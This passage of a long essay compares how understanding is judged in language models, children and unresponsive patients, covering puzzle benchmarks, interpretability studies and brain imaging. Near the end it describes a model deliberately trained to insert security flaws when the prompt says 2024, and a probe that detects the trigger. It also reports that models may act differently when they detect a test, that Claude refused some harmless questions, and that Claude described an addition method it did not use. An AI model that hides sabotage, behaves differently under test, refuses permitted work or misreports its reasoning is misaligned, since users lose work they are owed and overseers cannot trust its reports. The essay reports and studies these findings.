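People might also do the same if they received digits instead of pictures, since someone who saw only rows of numbers could easily think that their order mattered. Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested this. They reply that other researchers had used high scores on the digit version to argue that models reason with the abstractions people use, and that the scores alone don't support this conclusion. The reply is fair, but it leaves open whether people would have done any better with the digits.

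A model might also state a different rule from the one it used, like the children who said they had added and subtracted when they had taken a shortcut. In more than 90% of cases, the grid a model produced matched the rule it stated, even when the grid was wrong. This is good evidence that the stated rule and the grid are connected, though a model could still produce a grid using a different rule from the one it states.

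The researchers also ran 48 of the puzzles three times. Each model's rules fell into the same group all three times for only 54% to 56% of the puzzles. So we can't say that o3 has an unintended rule for a particular puzzle, because it may find the intended rule in one run and a pattern in the digits in another, and get the same mark both times.

Even so, knowing a rule can help an examiner decide what to ask next. Some ConceptARC puzzles show overlapping shapes and depend on which one is at the bottom. In one, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. That rule works when the other shapes cover much of the bottom one, and it would also have worked on the puzzle's other test grids. An examiner who had read the rule could make it fail by drawing a thin shape on top of a solid one.

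### Changing what shouldn't matter

Beger and colleagues ran one such test on a newer model, GPT-5.2. They replaced every digit in the original ARC puzzles with a symbol, so that 0 became an exclamation mark, 1 a question mark and so on, but changed nothing else. GPT-5.2's score fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. On a harder set of puzzles, it fell from about 23% to 17% and 13%.

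They attribute this to GPT-5.2 having adapted to the usual digits by training on similar puzzles. Unfamiliar symbols might also be a little harder for a model to process, whatever it trained on. Either way, GPT-5.2's score on the familiar version overstated how well it would do on the same puzzles with new symbols. The scores of the American pupils whose results dropped when researchers brought back the old test were misleading in a similar way.

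Psychologists can usually assume that a child hasn't seen their test before. A language model's training text may include the questions or close copies of them, and Melanie Mitchell writes in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that this seems to happen rather often. She adds that even a model that hasn't seen the exact question may be able to put together an answer from similar questions and their answers, which the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls "approximate retrieval".

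Researchers can keep their questions secret, as Kelly and colleagues did with 432 of their 544 questions. They can also alter a familiar question so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. Martha Lewis and Mitchell did this with puzzles on which an older model, GPT-3, had done better than people. In a typical puzzle, abc changes to abd, and the solver has to make the equivalent change to another string of letters.

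Suppose the puzzle comes with an altered alphabet in which e and m are swapped, so that it begins a, b, c, d, m. If abc changes to abd, then bcd should change to bcm, because m now follows d. A solver who uses the ordinary alphabet will answer bce. Lewis and Mitchell tried alphabets with some letters reordered and alphabets made of symbols. People did about as well as they had with the ordinary alphabet, but GPT-3 and its successors did substantially worse.

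Models still make this kind of mistake, though much less often. In about 8% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, the model answered the familiar version of the question or accepted a false assumption in it. These were less than 1% of all answers from the 18 models, on questions picked because models tend to fail them.

### Older results, and what has become of them

In 2023 Eliza Kosoy and colleagues gave written versions of classic child-development experiments to LaMDA, an early Google language model. Its answers were similar to children's on questions about social situations but very different on questions about cause and effect. LaMDA is now several generations out of date, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

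In 2024 Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank showed that a test can also hide a model's abilities. When a researcher asks a model whether a sentence is grammatical, it has to interpret the request as well as judge the grammar. Language models also assign a probability to any piece of text, so a researcher can instead check whether "the keys are here" gets a higher probability than "the keys is here". According to Mitchell, several fairly small models passed a grammar test based on probabilities but did badly when researchers asked them to judge the sentences.

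The probabilities were better evidence than the models' replies, much as babies' looking times were better evidence than their reaching. Like the times the children took to do their sums, the probabilities aren't answers to the examiner's question.

Some of the low scores in these studies no longer apply to the best models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 99.9% for that model on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in Chollet's series that requires solvers to explore unfamiliar environments. In the same announcement, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says Astra's performance is effectively level with people's. Astra solved 96% of the levels more efficiently than the human baseline. The scores from the ConceptARC study are therefore no longer evidence that models are worse than people at puzzles of this general kind.

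The best models have also become much better with pictures. On the visual families in *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 90% even when it had to give 16 correct answers. The three models in the ConceptARC study got about 5% of the grids right from pictures without Python. The tests differ, so the scores don't measure the improvement exactly, but the 5% score clearly doesn't show how well current models work with pictures.

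The finding about rules is harder to update, because a score of 99.9% doesn't include the reasons behind the answers and Beger and colleagues haven't repeated their analysis on models this capable. Astra may have found the intended ideas or other patterns that work almost as well. On a test as varied as ARC-AGI-3, the second possibility seems less likely than it did for o3, but the score doesn't rule it out.

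### A test-taker that can start again

An examiner can ask a machine the same question many times without earlier attempts affecting its answers. Kelly and colleagues collected 3,264 answers from each model, every one from a fresh start with no memory of the previous ones. A child who was asked the same question six times would remember it, get bored or learn from the practice. The examiner can therefore change one detail, ask the machine again and be fairly sure that any consistent difference in the answers comes from that detail.

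A model's score can depend on its settings and tools, so it is less clear what is being tested than it is with a child. Many models let users set how much reasoning they do before they answer. On the 16-answer standard, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35% at a low setting and 68% at its highest. In the ConceptARC study, o3's score on pictures rose from 6% to 29% when it could use Python. Children also do better with more time and scrap paper, but teachers have a good idea of what conditions are normal for a child. A claim about what a model understands should name the settings and tools used in the test.

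A company can also replace a model during a study. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash while writing their questions, but Google then began sending users to a newer version, so they had to leave the older one out of the results. Their conclusions about other models may also soon be out of date, since the next versions may make quite different mistakes.

Some failures have little to do with ability. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6% of the time, although the questions were harmless. Because one refusal can spoil 16 answers, these refusals alone lowered its score from 67% to 63%. Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures because they think a model shouldn't refuse such basic tasks. That is sensible for a measure of reliability, but not for a test of understanding, because a model that refuses to answer may still understand the question, as may a child who is too shy to answer.

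A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, which would make its results a poor guide to what it does at other times.

### Mitchell's six principles

Mitchell thinks that AI researchers need better methods more than they need harder benchmarks. Her advice draws on Michael Frank, who compared language models to an alien intelligence and pointed out that developmental psychologists have long studied another kind, human children. She also cites work by Konstantinos Voudouris, Lucy Cheke and Eric Schulz, who propose using methods from the study of animal minds. Her six principles are, in brief:

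1. Watch for your own tendency to see human qualities in whatever you are testing.
2. Doubt every explanation, especially your own, and design control conditions for the alternatives.
3. Vary the questions to see whether the ability carries over.
4. Be curious about the mechanism behind the performance.
5. Distinguish performance from competence.
6. Analyse the failures, and publish results that disappoint you.

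She illustrates the first principle with photographs of a baby, a monkey and a robot, all smiling. The baby is probably happy, but the monkey's smile is a sign of terror, and the robot is running a program that moves parts of its face. Similarly, an examiner may assume that a chatbot's fluent explanation means what it would mean from a student.

Mitchell considers the second principle perhaps the most important and says that AI researchers largely ignore it. In psychology, rival groups may spend years testing each other's explanations, as they did over whether babies prefer a helpful character. AI researchers have less reason to do this when a new model may replace the one they are studying within months, and Mitchell complains that AI conferences tend to dismiss such follow-up work as "incremental". But a good control condition, such as replacing the digits in a puzzle with symbols, can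 be reused on later models.

Examiners can follow nearly all of this advice by asking better questions and looking more closely at the answers. Even Mitchell's main example of curiosity about mechanisms, the ConceptARC study, relied on what the models wrote about their own rules. She calls such statements "only a first approximation" to an account of why a model gave its answer. She wants to know more about the mechanisms themselves, but says research on reading them directly is "still in its infancy".

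## Does looking inside a machine change the verdict?

Someone who can read a program can sometimes tell how it will do on a question before anyone asks it. LOOK-UP, the table of falling distances, has no entry for 2.5 seconds, so anyone who has seen the table can predict that it will fail there. We could therefore test whether looking inside is worthwhile by checking whether people who know the mechanism correctly predict success or failure on untried inputs. People who trust only answers should be able to accept this test, because the result depends on the program's answers to new questions.

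Language models are much harder to read than LOOK-UP, because nobody wrote the steps they follow. They are *neural networks*, which turn an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the numbers that control this arithmetic, called *weights*, until the outputs are good. Each new input then produces its own intermediate numbers, called *activations*. Researchers with full access to a model can record and change all these numbers, which nobody can do with a brain, but they have to work out what the numbers mean.

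### Reading a network and altering it

The usual tool for reading activations is a *probe*, a small separate program. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network that processes English sentences registers which words are nouns. She runs it on thousands of sentences in which she has marked the nouns, and records the activations for each word. She then trains the probe to recover her marks from the activations alone. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

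score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

where the x's are the activations, and the w's and b are numbers that the probe learns. A positive score means "noun". If the probe is right about sentences it wasn't trained on, the activations probably contain this information in a form that is easy to extract.

The probe might instead have memorised which words are nouns. To check, researchers give each word a random label and train a second probe to recover those labels. If the first probe gets 95% right and the second gets 90%, memorisation could explain most of the first probe's success, but that explanation is much less likely if the second gets only 55%.

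Even a good probe doesn't show that the network uses the information it finds. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of such methods, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that activations can include leftovers from earlier steps that no later step depends on. To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to *intervene*, which means changing the activations while the network is running and seeing what happens to the output.

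Beckmann and Queloz (2025) give an example in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern in an older model, Claude 3 Sonnet, that became active in response to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to text about it in several languages. When they held the pattern at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, it replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

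Interventions that have no effect are harder to interpret. If researchers erase some information and the output stays the same, the network may not need the information, or it may have another copy.

### The network that stopped memorising

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to do *modular addition*, which is like adding on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. On this clock, 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is one full turn plus 13. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible questions, without giving it the rule, and tested it on the rest.

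The network soon got every training question right but did badly on questions it had not been trained on, as a lookup table would. The researchers kept training it on the same examples, and after about 10,000 passes through them, its score on the other questions rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump *grokking*. In these experiments it depended on a constant penalty on large weights, which makes a long list of memorised answers harder to keep.

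By studying the weights and activations, Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network adds. It treats each number as a rotation. To add a and b, it combines the two rotations, and full turns cancel out by themselves. It then gives each possible answer c a score based on

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where k is the number of times the dial goes round as the clock goes round once. This score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. With k = 1 the method would be too imprecise, because 14 would score 0.998 when the answer is 13. The network instead combines five dials, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and that neighbour scores about −2.

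The researchers tested this explanation by removing frequencies. When they removed the five frequencies, the network did no better than chance. When they removed all the others, it did slightly better than before.

They then made the same two changes to versions of the network from earlier in its training. The general procedure had been developing steadily while the test scores were still low. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), a follow-up study, describes the memorised answers as noise that hampered the procedure until further training removed them. During this period the network already contained much of a procedure for the questions it was getting wrong, but an examiner who marked its answers would have concluded that it had only memorised.

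This was hindsight, since the researchers worked out what to measure by studying the finished network and already knew when its scores had jumped. Nobody needed to understand the mechanism to find out how well the finished network could add, because it could be tested on all 12,769 questions.

Later work did make predictions. Barez and colleagues describe an explanation of grokking in which memorised answers compete with a general procedure. Memorised answers take up more of the network as the number of examples grows, but the procedure doesn't. If so, a network that has learned the procedure should go back to memorising when its training continues on a small enough set of examples, and a network trained on an intermediate number should learn to generalise only partly. Experiments confirmed both predictions. These predictions are about the effects of different training, not the answers to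 particular sums, but a network's perfect score would have given an examiner no reason to expect that it could lose its ability in this way.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced what happens inside Claude 3.5 when it adds 36 and 59. As Beckmann and Queloz summarise the result, several calculations run side by side. One estimates the sum at about 92. Another finds that the sum ends in 5, and a third that it ends in 95. The first two are nearly enough, because 95 is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

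When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. Most teachers would accept this. But an explanation lets an examiner skip further questions only if the candidate actually used the method it describes, and Claude apparently hadn't, at least not in that form. Beckmann and Queloz do see some resemblance between carrying and the calculations that find the last digits. The Anthropic researchers found this mismatch by looking inside the model, whereas Siegler and Stern could detect a similar one in children by timing their answers.

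The discovery is a good reason to distrust Claude's explanation, but not its arithmetic. The answer was right, and estimating the size while working out the last digits separately could be reliable for many sums.

An examiner could use the mechanism to work out what mistakes to look for. If the estimate were too far off and the calculation of the last two digits also failed, Claude might answer 85 or 105. A child who forgets to carry would write 85 too, but never 105. She would have no trouble with 31 + 54, where there is nothing to carry, but Claude's estimate could still be wrong. The examiner could collect Claude's wrong answers and see which pattern they fit. By itself, though, the study of 36 + 59 explains an answer that the researchers already had, so it doesn't meet the practical test.

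### A board the network never saw

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A single move can change the colour of discs in several directions, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show who holds each square.

Beckmann and Queloz describe a 2023 study in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on such lists, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. In one version, they left out every game that began with a particular opening, about a quarter of the possible games. The model still made legal moves in those games, so it can't have been repeating memorised games.

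Li's team then trained probes to read the state of each square from the activations. Linear probes did badly. More complex probes had error rates as low as 1.7%, but a complex probe may compute part of the answer itself. In a second study, Nanda and others trained linear probes to classify discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of "black" or "white", and these were almost perfect. The network apparently represents each disc in relation to the player whose turn it is.

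Both teams also altered this internal board. When Li's team changed the colour of a disc in the activations, for example, the network made moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one.

This meets the practical test, because anyone who knew about the internal board and the rules of Othello could predict which moves would become legal. No ordinary question could have made the activations represent a different board from the one described by the list of moves.

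Near the end of a game, the network seems to depend less on its internal board and to use simpler rules instead. Other researchers found components that just make certain moves, such as those to the edge of the board, more likely late in the game. An examiner who knew only about the internal board might wrongly expect the last few moves to be as dependable as those in the middle.

### Streets that could not exist

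*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tested networks that had learned to predict taxi routes turn by turn. Chen and colleagues point out that one network predicted routes well, but the map implied by its predictions contained impossible streets. The researchers discovered this from the network's outputs, by comparing sequences of predicted turns.

Their method relies on the fact that if two routes on a map end at the same junction, any way onward that is possible after one is also possible after the other. Similarly, if two different series of coins and pushes both leave a turnstile unlocked, it will respond the same way to whatever comes next. A network with a correct map should therefore allow the same continuations after both routes.

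One network, trained on random drives through the streets, did so 100% of the time when the researchers compared only the next turn. The figure fell to 50% when they also compared longer continuations, so checking only the next turn would have missed the problem.

The researchers applied the same method to two of Li's Othello networks, one trained on random computer-generated games and the other on championship games. The networks' predictions suggested that the first had learned how the board works and that the second hadn't. The researchers then replaced a predicted move in each game with a different legal one. The first network went on to produce nearly perfect games, while the second failed immediately. So a judgment about what each network had learned, based only on outputs, correctly predicted how it would do on new inputs.

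Looking inside had given a more favorable picture of the championship network. Li's team had measured which squares on the internal board most influenced each network's moves. For the first network, only the squares that made a move legal mattered much, but the championship network also responded to squares far away. Beckmann and Queloz compare this to the way expert players consider the whole board, and note that many philosophers see grasping how parts depend on one another as a hallmark of understanding. Responding to the whole board may well help the network guess what a champion would play, but it didn't help the network cope with a legal move it hadn't predicted.

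### Different mechanisms side by side

Beckmann and Queloz, whose later paper separates understanding from competence, think that findings like these justify saying that language models understand some things, as long as one specifies the kind of understanding. They distinguish three tiers:

1. *Conceptual understanding* connects different appearances of the same thing, as the Golden Gate Bridge pattern did with pictures and several languages.
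2. *State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan played basketball. It can also keep track of facts that change, such as the position in an Othello game.
3. *Principled understanding* replaces a collection of separate facts with a rule that produces them, as happened in the modular addition network.

Beckmann and Queloz also stress that a language model rarely has only one mechanism for a task. They describe it as a "motley mix" in which memorised text, rules of thumb and general procedures all contribute to the output at the same time. They compare it to an enormous committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone. A language model is therefore harder to judge than Block's imaginary machine, which only looked things up, because the model may look up one answer, work out the next, and do some of both for a third.

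So an examiner who finds a sound procedure inside a model can't assume that the procedure will determine the answer. Beckmann and Queloz cite research on syllogisms, in which a conclusion follows from two premises. The researchers found a *circuit*, a group of components that together do one job, which handled the logic correctly. But other mechanisms responded to how plausible the statements were, and could overwhelm the circuit. Models are more likely to accept "all apples are edible fruits, and all edible fruits are fruits, so all apples are fruits" than an equally valid argument concluding that some apples are institutions. An examiner who knew about both mechanisms would expect mistakes on valid arguments with absurd premises, even if the model had done well on sensible ones.

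A 2025 study by Merullo and colleagues tried to separate memory from more general abilities. The researchers estimated which of a model's weights matter for many inputs and which matter for only a few. After they removed the second group, the model recited less memorised text and got worse at answering factual questions from memory, but it largely kept its ability to reason logically. An examiner who suspected memorised answers could give a model the same test before and after such a removal. A large drop in its score would support the suspicion, though it wouldn't prove that the model had memorised those questions.

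### When several explanations fit

A careful account of a network's mechanism can still be wrong or incomplete. *A Toy Model of Universality* extended the work on modular addition to related operations, such as combining two rearrangements of a few objects, and proposed an explanation of how networks learn them. According to Barez and colleagues, other researchers argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and offered a different one. In 2025 a third group showed that both were incomplete and proposed a broader account that included them. All three groups studied networks far simpler than a modern language model.

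Méloux and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that more than one mechanism can fit the same data about a network. Researchers may also disagree about whether two mechanisms are really different. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier work in which networks trained with different settings seemed to solve modular addition in different ways. It argues that these solutions are versions of one abstract procedure. If so, whether two networks use the same method depends on how detailed the description is.

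Wittgenstein's pupil presented a similar problem, because many rules fit any series of numbers he might write. Intervening inside a network can rule out many explanations of its answers but still leave several. For example, a lookup table could have given all the same answers as the finished modular addition network, but it wouldn't explain why removing five particular frequencies ruined the network's answers.

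Someone who relies on answers can also object that the researchers checked all these explanations against behaviour. They concluded that the five frequencies mattered because removing them made the answers worse, and that the Othello network used its internal board because altering the board changed its moves. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that conclusions about internal representations often depend on patterns of performance, and in those cases are indirect evidence at best.

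Wittgenstein made much the same point about inner processes, and his has the same limit here. Once researchers have linked a mechanism to behaviour on some inputs, they may be able to use it to predict behaviour on others, just as doctors can use an X-ray to find a disease before the patient has symptoms.

### How far the methods reach in 2026

Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to explain. Most methods for finding circuits explain why a model produced a single *token*, which is a word or part of a word, while a long answer may contain thousands. One leading technique can take thousands of hours of processor time on a model with 9 billion weights, and is still impractical for the largest models. Researchers also tend to publish the examples that worked, so it is hard to know how often these methods fail.

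Some researchers have trained language models to describe another model's activations in ordinary English. This would make mechanisms much easier to inspect, but studies in 2026 found that the describing model often infers the original input and bases its description on that. The description can then sound right while revealing little about how the other model was processing the input.

It is especially hard to show that a mechanism is absent. Barez and colleagues say one of the main reasons to look inside a model is that behavioural tests can show that it has an ability but not that it lacks one. But they also warn that researchers who find no sign of a mechanism in part of a network can't rule it out, since it may be in the part they didn't examine.

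Perhaps the clearest success on the practical test involves a fault that researchers created deliberately. They trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. An examiner who set only 2023 tasks would find nothing wrong, much as someone testing an adding program with random sums would almost certainly miss one faulty line.

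In 2024 another team built a simple probe for this model by comparing its activations on pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one in which the assistant said it was doing something dangerous and one in which it said it wasn't. The team used no examples of the trigger or the flawed code. Given one prompt that would set off the fault and one that wouldn't, the probe could still distinguish them more than 99% of the time. Anyone who had passed the model on its 2023 answers would have had good reason to reconsider after seeing this result.

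The team thought the probe worked because the two kinds of prompt produced very different activations. An ordinary gap in understanding, such as a procedure that sometimes loses a carried digit, might not leave such an obvious trace. The team also knew that the model had a hidden fault, whereas an examiner usually doesn't know whether there is one.

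## Does looking inside a person ever change the verdict?

The argument for judging machines as we judge children starts from the fact that teachers credit a child with understanding without inspecting her brain. This is true of ordinary lessons, partly because schools don't have brain scanners. But neuroscientists have scanned schoolchildren for decades, partly in the hope of helping teachers, and doctors sometimes scan patients to find out whether they can follow an instruction. Both groups often use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity.

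### Judging lessons by brain scans

Bowers (2016), in *The Practical and Principled Problems with Educational Neuroscience*, argued that brain research had not produced a single new and effective way of teaching, and probably never would. He made an exception for medical treatments, such as the implants that help deaf children learn language. But for judging whether a lesson has worked, he wrote, "the only relevant measure of performance is behavioral". This is close to the claim that correct answers are the only usable evidence of understanding, though he was writing about teaching.

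Some remedial programmes for dyslexia, a persistent difficulty in learning to read, train children's movements instead of their reading. The neuroscientist Usha Goswami had suggested that brain imaging could measure directly whether such programmes improve reading. Bowers replied that this was backwards, because the direct way to find out is to test the children's reading.

Schools that judged lessons by brain scans could adopt lessons that don't work and reject lessons that do. Three imaging studies seemed to support Fast ForWord, a set of computer programs that trains children to process sounds, but researchers who combined the results of reading and language tests found no benefit. In *The Role of Brain Activity in Characterizing Successful Reading Intervention*, Krafnick and colleagues (2022) arranged 90 hours of reading lessons for 31 dyslexic children. The children's reading improved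 after the lessons, but not after a comparison period in which they had maths lessons or nothing extra. Yet the researchers found no change in the group's brain activity. The children's brains must have changed, since they had learned something, but perhaps the changes differed too much from child to child to show up in an average.

Other researchers have had similar trouble. Perdue and colleagues (2022) combined eight studies that scanned people before and after reading lessons, and found no significant change in brain activity. *The balance between stability and plasticity of the visual word form area* (2026) describes the evidence on the part of the brain that responds to written words as mixed. According to Stanford Bio-X, a research institute, this area is smaller on average in dyslexic children and missing in some, and children with a smaller area tend to read less well. But if a girl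 reads fluently, a small area on her scan is no reason to say she can't read.

Paul Howard-Jones and colleagues replied to Bowers that if psychology can improve teaching, and neuroscience can improve psychology, it makes no sense to rule out neuroscience in advance. In *Psychology not Educational Neuroscience is the way forward for improving educational outcomes* (2016), Bowers answered that neuroscience might improve psychology in ways that are no use to teachers.

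One of their examples does involve a verdict on children, the diagnosis of dyslexia. For many years, the usual definition covered poor readers with a high IQ but not those with a low one. Researchers then found similar differences in brain scans of both groups, which suggested that both should get help. Bowers agreed, but pointed out that behavioural studies had already found that both groups had the same difficulties with the sounds of words and benefited from the same teaching, so the scans added support to a change that was already justified.

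### Predicting who will learn

Gabrieli (2016), in *The Promise of Educational Neuroscience*, accepted that schools should measure their success by what children can do, but defended using brain scans to predict which children will benefit from a kind of teaching before they have spent years failing at it. In one of his examples, third-graders received eight weeks of maths tutoring. Tests of IQ, memory and mathematics didn't predict who would gain most, but the size and connections of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, did.

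His most striking example was a study he had helped to run, *Neural systems predicting long-term outcome in dyslexia* (Hoeft, McCandliss and colleagues, 2011). It followed 25 dyslexic children (average age 14) and 20 typical readers for two and a half years. At the start, the children took standard reading and language tests that gave 17 scores. They also lay in a scanner and judged whether pairs of printed words rhymed. The researchers later divided the dyslexic children into two groups by how much their word reading had improved relative to their age.

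None of the 17 scores predicted how much a dyslexic child would improve, but activity in an area at the front right of the brain did, and so did the structure of a bundle of nerve fibres on the same side. A program that used these two measures put 72% of the children in the correct group. Another program, which used the pattern of activity across the whole brain, got 92% right, when guessing would have got about half. For each prediction, it was trained on 24 children and then classified the one left out.

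With 25 children, 92% means 23 correct predictions. The blogger deevybee (2010) worked out from the published graph that the program got only 21 right, or 84%, if the children are divided into two equal groups, as the researchers said they were. She also noticed that the group with larger gains did no better than the other on the test the researchers had used to diagnose dyslexia. She thought the prediction was good but the study was "far from being conclusive".

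When Hoeft and colleagues added the test scores to the whole-brain pattern, accuracy fell to 80%, and when they added the scores to the other two brain measures, it fell to 48%, no better than guessing. With enough children to learn from, a program should learn to ignore scores that don't help, so 25 children were probably too few, which is a reason for some caution about the study's findings.

Bowers had suspected that simpler information, such as whether a child's parents were dyslexic, would predict improvement as well as a scan. Gabrieli checked and found that 57% of the children in the group that improved had a dyslexic parent, compared with 50% in the other group, so family history would have been little help.

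Bowers's complaint about replication was stronger. He drew on a 2015 review of 72 imaging studies, 61 of which had only found correlations with outcomes that the researchers already knew. Bowers compared this to predicting past stock market crashes. He could not find any study relevant to education that had tested its predictions on a new, independent group.

Of the later studies, the one by Krafnick and colleagues is the closest to a replication. Before the reading lessons began, brain activity predicted which children would gain most, but age, IQ, sex and eight tests of reading and related skills did not. However, the activity was on both sides of the brain and further back than in the 2011 study, and part of the relationship appeared only in girls. The children were also younger and did a different task in the scanner, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they don't confirm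 that any particular pattern predicts improvement.

More recent reviews are cautiously favourable. *From brain to education through machine learning* finds that few studies have predicted later reading in children whose data weren't used to build the prediction. *Unraveling individual differences in learning potential* concludes that brain measures improve on behavioural tests alone but are unlikely to become part of routine screening. Yeatman (2025), in *The Virtuous Cycle between Education and Neuroscience*, says brain differences in infancy predict some but not all later differences in learning.

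Even if these predictions prove reliable, they are about what a child will learn, not what she understands now. When the 2011 study began, the dyslexic children who would later improve read no better than those who wouldn't, so the scans gave no reason to change anyone's marks. *Neural processing of vision and language in kindergarten* found that when children who couldn't yet read were scanned, their brains' response to faces predicted how fluently they would read two years later. That response clearly doesn't show that a child already understands written words.

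Even information that isn't about the child can help predict how well the child will learn. Bowers cites a study that used behavioural tests and family information, including how well the parents could work with the sounds of words, to correctly classify 88% of 102 young children as future good or poor readers.

Ryle thought that having a skill includes being ready to learn. If he was right, a scan that predicts how much a child will learn might also reveal something about the skill she has now. But the predictions in these studies could equally reflect how the brain supports learning in general.

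### Patients who cannot respond

Doctors have used scans to judge what a person understands at the time of the scan. After a severe brain injury, some patients are awake but show no outward sign of awareness, a condition called the vegetative state. If a doctor asks such a patient to move a hand and nothing happens, the patient might have understood but been unable to move.

In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned a 23-year-old woman who was still in a vegetative state five months after her injury. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* describes how they asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. Blood flow increased in different regions for the two tasks, much as it did in healthy volunteers. The researchers took this as evidence that she was aware and following the instructions.

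Her brain might have reacted to the word "tennis" without her knowing what to do. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* distinguishes patients who follow instructions from those whose brains process speech without evidence of conscious processing. Researchers detect the first group with tasks that a patient has to keep up for minutes, so a brief reaction to a word wouldn't be enough.

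*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) combined results for 353 brain-injured adults from six centres. The patients had fMRI, EEG (electroencephalography, which records electrical activity through the scalp), or both.

| Followed instructions at the bedside? | Patients | Responded on fMRI or EEG |
|---|---|---|
| No | 241 | 60 (25%) |
| Yes | 112 | 43 (38%) |

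The often-quoted one in four comes from the first row. Some of those 241 patients showed other signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. Among patients in a coma or vegetative state, the published percentages work out at about one in five. The one-in-four figure may not apply to other patients, because many in the study had survived for months and all had access to a specialist centre. The rate also ranged from 2% to 45% between centres, which used different tasks and recruited different patients.

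The second row shows that Bodien and colleagues found no response on fMRI or EEG in 69 of the 112 patients who could follow instructions at the bedside. Even healthy volunteers sometimes failed when the centres first tried out their methods, with success rates between 70% and 100% in small groups. The tasks may demand more memory and concentration than moving a hand, and the centres set strict standards to avoid mistaking random activity for a response. A scan that finds no response is therefore weak evidence that a patient doesn't understand.

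The two methods also agreed with each other barely more often than chance, scoring between 0.02 and 0.04 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is less surprising if both miss many patients and patients are more alert on some days than others. But it means that one method can't do much to confirm a result from the other.

A positive result can still be a good reason to change a verdict. Doctors and families sometimes have to decide whether to withdraw life-sustaining treatment, and they may decide differently if they believe the patient can understand them.

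### Is a scan another way to answer?

Someone who thinks that answers are the only usable evidence can reply that Owen's patient did answer. She followed the researchers' instruction, and they used a scanner to detect her response because she couldn't move, much as an examiner might let a pupil with a broken arm answer aloud. An examiner could in principle agree with such a patient that imagining tennis means "yes" and imagining her home means "no", and then ask her whether 7 + 5 is 12.

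The history of these scans supports this reply. Researchers knew which patterns to look for because they had already seen them in volunteers who could show in ordinary ways that they understood the instructions. Bodien and colleagues still call bedside examination the reference standard, and when a patient followed instructions at the bedside but not in the scanner, they didn't conclude that the patient had failed to understand.

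The reply is good, but it needs a limit. If all brain activity counts as an answer, nothing researchers find in a brain could be any other kind of evidence, and the claim that answers are the only evidence becomes true by definition. A sensible limit is to count brain activity as an answer only if the person produces it deliberately, in response to a request. Imagining tennis when asked to counts, but the activity that predicted children's reading doesn't, because the children were judging rhymes, not trying to produce a pattern in their brains. By the same standard, the board that researchers found inside the Othello network isn't an answer.

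To interpret the woman's scan, Owen's team had to rely on the volunteers' answers and also assume that her damaged brain produced this pattern for the same reason a healthy one would. They had good grounds for this, because she was human and had presumably understood such instructions before her injury. Researchers who study language models have no group of machines that everyone already agrees can understand, so they can't learn to interpret a model's activity in quite this way.

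### When answers are missing and when they are plentiful

Teachers can fairly say that answers are the only practical evidence of what a child currently understands, provided that the child can speak, write and point, and that "answers" includes explanations and mistakes. Asking another question is cheaper than a scan and usually more informative. For patients who can't respond outwardly, the claim is false if "answers" means responses that someone can see or hear. It may be true if "answers" includes deliberate responses that only a scanner can detect, but then an examiner sometimes has to look inside a person to find the answer.

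In all the hospital cases, the scan led researchers to credit a patient with understanding that her outward behaviour had not shown. Critics of language models usually want to do the reverse and deny that a system understands, even when it answers well, because of how it produces its answers. A comparable human case would be someone who passed every arithmetic test but whose brain scan showed that she didn't understand arithmetic. None of these studies of pupils or patients found such a person.
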